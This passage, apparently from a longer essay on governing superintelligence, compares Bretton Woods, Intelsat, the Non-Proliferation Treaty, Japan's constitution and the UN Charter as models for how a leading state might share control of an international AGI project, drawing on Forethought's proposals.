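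Strong states do sometimes keep to an end date. In 1977 the United States signed treaties promising to hand over the Panama Canal at the end of 1999, and the Senate approved them with one vote to spare. The United States gave up the canal on time, even though it had invaded Panama in December 1989 to remove its ruler, Manuel Noriega. But keeping the canal would have angered much of Latin America and invited sabotage, and the canal mattered less to American power than it once had. Control of superintelligence would be worth far more, and an all-powerful leader would have less to fear from angry neighbours.

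The other members would therefore need a means of enforcement that the leader could not remove. Forethought's draft treaty puts half of the project's computing power on American territory and half in other founding countries. A variant would let each founder destroy its own chips if it thought that others were breaking the terms. This threat is weak because a founder that carried it out would lose its own computing power while the United States kept its half.

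Members could also write the end date into the AI's instructions, so that the system would stop obeying the interim board when its term expired. But anyone able to retrain the model alone could delete that instruction. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key so that, say, at least five of nine holders must combine their parts to use it, and the founders could encrypt the weights with such a key. This would prevent a secret change only if no member had kept an unencrypted copy.

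The treaty would also have to state what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the interim rules simply continue, the member that benefits most from them has a reason to stall. If the whole treaty lapses, the United States is left with the largest share of the computing power and no obligations. A better default would hurt the strongest member most, for example by halting the largest systems everywhere until the members agree on new terms. This default would still require inspectors in American data centres and a US government willing to let them in.

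## Other founding settlements under the same tests

Governments can miss the deadline for replacing interim rules and still replace them. Intelsat's members planned to have permanent rules by 1970 but didn't get them until 1973. The interim rules stayed in force until then, and the United States still gave up the majority it held under them.

Four other settlements from the same period help to show which features of the UN's founding mattered: the Bretton Woods monetary agreements of 1944, Japan's constitution of 1946, Intelsat, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They differ in whether several powers could check one another, whether the leaders had earned their privilege in a shared effort, what the weaker parties could withhold, and whether those parties consented.

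### Bretton Woods

Delegates from 44 countries met in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944 and founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. American and British officials had done most of the drafting beforehand, as they did with the Charter. Keynes, who led the British side, wanted a scheme that could have required the United States to supply as much as $23 billion in credit. Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury insisted on a fixed limit, and the American contribution to the Fund came to $2.75 billion.

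Each member of the Fund had 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota, the amount it paid in. The United States had 28 per cent of the votes, Britain 13 per cent and the Soviet Union 12 per cent. Changing the Fund's rules required three-fifths of the members with four-fifths of the votes, so only the United States could block a change by itself.

In theory the quotas came from a formula based on national income, reserves and trade. Raymond Mikesell, the Treasury economist who wrote it, later recalled that White had told him roughly what it should produce, with the United States first, Britain at about half the US quota, then the Soviet Union and China. The wartime alliance therefore influenced the ranking, and the French protested at coming behind China.

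Most countries wanted dollars and had little to withhold in return. Britain could have kept its trade preferences within the empire, but it needed the American loan. Parliament approved the loan and the Bretton Woods agreements in the same week of December 1945. The British won a clause that let members restrict dealings in any currency the Fund declared scarce, which in practice meant the dollar, but the Fund has never applied it.

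At Bretton Woods, the Soviet delegation negotiated a large quota in the International Monetary Fund and signed the conference's Final Act, but the Soviet government did not ratify by the deadline of 31 December 1945. The Fund opened without it, and Russia joined only in 1992. An order can therefore begin without one of the two strongest powers. But the Soviet Union traded little with the Fund's members and could do the Fund little harm by staying out. An AI power that refused to join a treaty could go on training the systems the treaty was meant to control.

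Part of the American position ended in August 1971, when President Nixon, without consulting the Fund, stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold. The United States kept its veto because members raised the majority required for the most important decisions to 85 per cent as the American share of the votes fell towards 20 per cent. It now has about 16.5 per cent of the votes and can still block those decisions alone.

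### Intelsat

Intelsat had one clear leader, the United States, which launched its first communications satellite in 1958, seven years before the Soviet Union and sixteen years before any European country, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Comsat, a private company that Congress authorised in 1962 to set up a global system, raised $200 million from investors and had ordered the first satellite before any foreign government signed.

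Washington brought other countries into the satellite system without much pressure from them. It wanted to impress developing countries, and a purely American system would have undermined that aim. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich countries. And it needed some cooperation, because governments had to allow ground stations on their territory and radio frequencies were allocated by an international body in which each state had one vote. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they could not build one, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

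The interim agreement of August 1964 gave the United States 61 per cent of the votes, Britain 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany 6.1 per cent each, according to the annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Newcomers could take up to 17 per cent of the total, which would reduce the American share only to 50.6 per cent, so the United States was sure of a majority. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 per cent, which must be a slip. A share of that size could have fallen to 49.9 per cent.

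Fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, budgets and launches, needed more than a majority. The votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member, the United States, by at least 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the Americans also needed some European support. After sixty days without agreement on some of these matters, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points, the combined share of those three countries. On those matters, Europe could therefore delay a decision but not prevent it. Any member could leave on three months' notice.

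All sides expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans accepted poor terms in return for a promise of new ones, and the agreement required the United States to convene a conference to write them. The conference opened in February 1969 and finished the text in May 1971. Under the new rules, printed in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), no board member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much its country used the system. Important decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, or the agreement of all but three board members. The United States could therefore no longer block a decision that nearly everyone else wanted. An assembly of all member states, with one vote each, could also make recommendations on general policy.

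The United States could have prevented this, because the new agreement needed approval from states that held two-thirds of the old quotas, and the old rules had no end date. But by 1971 the United States had achieved most of what it wanted. Intelsat had global coverage in time for the moon landing in 1969, and it used the high-orbit satellites that Washington preferred, which needed only simple ground stations. The American majority mattered less than it had in 1964, and refusing to give it up would have encouraged the Europeans to build their own system.

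They did so soon afterwards in any case. The United States agreed to launch the Franco-German satellite Symphonie only if its owners did not use it commercially. European governments then developed their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

Intelsat is the best evidence that one leader can found an order by agreement and later accept a smaller role in it. But it governed only one service. An American government that lost a vote on satellite contracts still had its army, its economy and its other satellites, and the armed forces used separate systems for their secret communications. Giving up a majority in a body that controlled superintelligence would mean giving up much more.

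### Intelsat as a model for AGI

In their Forethought report, Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill treat Intelsat as proof that several governments can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance, and they think it shows that sharing can serve the leader better than acting alone. Intelsat went from an American law to a signed agreement in only two years, and from that speed they conclude that a leader should start with a few allies, sign interim rules first, and weight the votes but require more than a majority for the largest decisions. MacAskill's later plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" follows this advice. It gives allies a small role, which Forethought expects will make the plan more acceptable in Washington and less bureaucratic.

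Forethought's report notes that governments had developed much of the satellite technology, while companies lead in AI, and that AGI would matter more to armies than satellites did. It also describes two differences that might make agreement easier. The United States depends on foreign suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment, so its allies have more to bargain with. The benefits of AGI would also be far larger, so even a small share would be worth having.

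The argument about benefits works for money but not for power. A country that receives 2 per cent of a vast new income is richer than before, but one whose share of the world's military strength falls from 4 to 2 per cent is less safe, even if its own forces have improved. Allies might therefore be harder to satisfy with a small share than they were in 1964.

A more serious difference is whether the lead is expected to grow or shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States might be less willing to trade long-term influence for early control if its dominance were growing. Yet the plan relies on that trade. The allies accept an American majority at first because they expect better terms later.

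The voting rules in the plan could also let the United States take every major decision alone. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leaves out the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree to a major decision, so it requires only two-thirds of the votes. The draft lets companies buy some of the last 23 per cent of the equity, without voting rights. If companies bought all of it and the count excluded their shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, which is just over two-thirds. In 1964 the drafters avoided this problem by setting the required vote a fixed distance above the largest member's votes.

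In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom objects to international projects more generally. He argues that many international organisations are slow, and that no international organisation runs a frontier AI project today, nor does any national government as far as the public knows. Intelsat is a partial answer, because it hired companies to do the work, as MacAskill's project would. But Comsat already had a satellite on order when the governments signed, so Intelsat is better evidence that an international body can take over a technology than that it can invent one. Forethought also acknowledges that an international project might fall behind competitors and that more participants could make the model weights harder to secure.

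MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion based on software alone would be fairly modest, and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what its designers intend.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as any country that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five were exempt from these obligations, though they had not earned the exemption through any service to the others.

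The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty are the same countries that hold permanent seats on the Security Council, but neither privilege came from the other. In 1968 the government in Taiwan still held China's seat and signed the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, while the government in Beijing had the bomb but no seat.

The United States and the Soviet Union led the talks in Geneva on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in August 1967 they presented identical drafts to a committee of eighteen nations. West Germany, Sweden, Japan and India were weaker, but they had a strong threat because they could all have built bombs. The states without nuclear weapons got a guaranteed right to peaceful nuclear technology, a promise from the five nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, and a limit on the treaty's duration. After 25 years, a majority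 of the members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or only for fixed periods.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of disarmament has produced much less than the countries without nuclear weapons hoped. The world's stockpile rose to about 70,000 warheads in 1986 before falling to about 12,000, and all five of the nuclear powers recognized by the treaty still have nuclear weapons. Even so, in May 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. Letting it lapse would not have disarmed the five and would have made it easier for other countries to build bombs. Each of the five can also veto any amendment.

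Consent to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was real, because states could refuse. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three are believed to have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

A similar treaty for AI might let the states with the most capable systems on a certain date keep them, while the others promised not to train their own. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars often look to the treaty's inspectorate as a model for AI, and also reports the worry that AI will develop faster than institutions can respond. Weaker states might also give up more than they did under the nuclear treaty. Japan and Germany grew rich without nuclear weapons, and the treaty protected their right to nuclear power. A country that gave up the most capable AI might give up much of its future growth,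 because the same system can be useful to both a factory and an army.

### Japan's constitution

Of the four cases, Japan's constitution is the clearest example of an imposed order. In February 1946 Douglas MacArthur, the American general in charge of the occupation, rejected the Japanese government's cautious revision of the old constitution, and his staff wrote a new one in about a week. On 13 February General Courtney Whitney gave it to Japanese ministers who had expected to discuss their own draft. He told them that accepting it was the best way to protect the emperor, whom some Allies wanted to try as a war criminal.

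MacArthur was in a hurry because the Far Eastern Commission, a body of eleven countries, was about to gain authority over constitutional change. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China each had a veto in it. When it first met on 26 February, the Japanese government was already working from the American text, so a veto gave the other three powers little protection against a leader that had already acted.

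The Japanese also had some leverage. MacArthur relied on Japanese officials to run the country, and in January he had warned Washington that he might need a million troops if the Allies put the emperor on trial. Japanese negotiators got a parliament with two chambers instead of one, and legislators added a right to a minimum standard of living. Japanese women voted for the first time in the election that chose the lower house, which passed the constitution in August by 421 votes to 8. But the occupiers could have imposed the constitution, and they censored any mention of their part in drafting it.

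Japan's constitution gave the Americans no vote or seat. Their lasting privilege came from a separate 1951 treaty that let their forces stay in the country, where about 50,000 troops remain.

The occupation ended in April 1952, and Japan has never amended the constitution. The Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed for most of the period since 1955, has always wanted to revise it, but an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of all members of each chamber and a majority in a referendum. Governments have reinterpreted the text instead, and Japan has had armed forces since 1954 despite the article renouncing war.

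This is evidence that people can come to accept an order they did not choose. But the occupier gave sovereignty back to Japan, and later voters could support parties that wanted to keep the constitution or change it. The Soviet Union also imposed governments on eastern Europe after the war, which lasted forty years. When it became clear in 1989 that Soviet troops would no longer defend them, people removed those governments within months. Nobody can tell whether people accept an imposed order until they are free to reject it, and an AI leader with a decisive strategic advantage might never give them that freedom.

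### The cases compared

The table sets the four settlements beside the founding of the UN. Some of the entries are matters of judgement, especially those on leverage.

| Founding | Several checking powers? | Privilege earned by shared effort? | Leverage of weaker parties | Consent? | What became of the privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bretton Woods, 1944 | No, once the Soviet Union stayed out | Slightly, through the ranking of quotas | Low | Yes, though many needed American money | The US veto survives, but the gold link ended in 1971 |
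| UN Charter, 1945 | Yes, but only two in practice | Partly | Some, as a group | Yes, except in the colonies | Seats and veto unchanged |
| Japan's constitution, 1946 | On paper, but too late to matter | No | Some, through cooperation with the occupation | Not freely at the time | The occupation ended in 1952, but American bases remain |
| Intelsat, 1964 | No | No | Some, and rising | Yes | The American share fell from 61 per cent to 40 at most |
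| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Two, as leaders of the talks | No | High for the few that could build a bomb | Yes | Exemption made indefinite in 1995 |

Shared effort seems to matter least, since the nuclear exemption has lasted for more than half a century without it. The United States led both Bretton Woods and Intelsat, and it sought agreement without needing an equal to check it. In each case it wanted something it could not get alone, such as trading partners with stable currencies or ground stations on foreign soil. An AI leader that wanted nothing of the kind would have less reason to bargain.

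Intelsat and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both required their members to reconsider the terms, but only Intelsat's members reduced the leader's privilege when they did. By 1971 European governments could plausibly hope to have their own satellites, so they had a better alternative than in 1964. States without nuclear weapons had no better alternative in 1995 than in 1968. A date for renegotiation therefore helps the weaker side most if its alternatives have improved by then. If an AI leader's advantage kept growing, the leader could keep its privileges after the expiry date in Forethought's plan, as the nuclear states did in 1995.

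Five cases are too few to prove any of this. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, so most combinations have no example here, and many other differences could explain the results. The cases are also not independent, because the United States led or jointly led all of them within 25 years. They may reveal more about American policy in that period than about leaders in general. The sample also leaves out failed settlements such as the Baruch Plan, in which the United States had a technological lead and offered to share control, as it did with Intelsat, but could not get the Soviet Union to agree.
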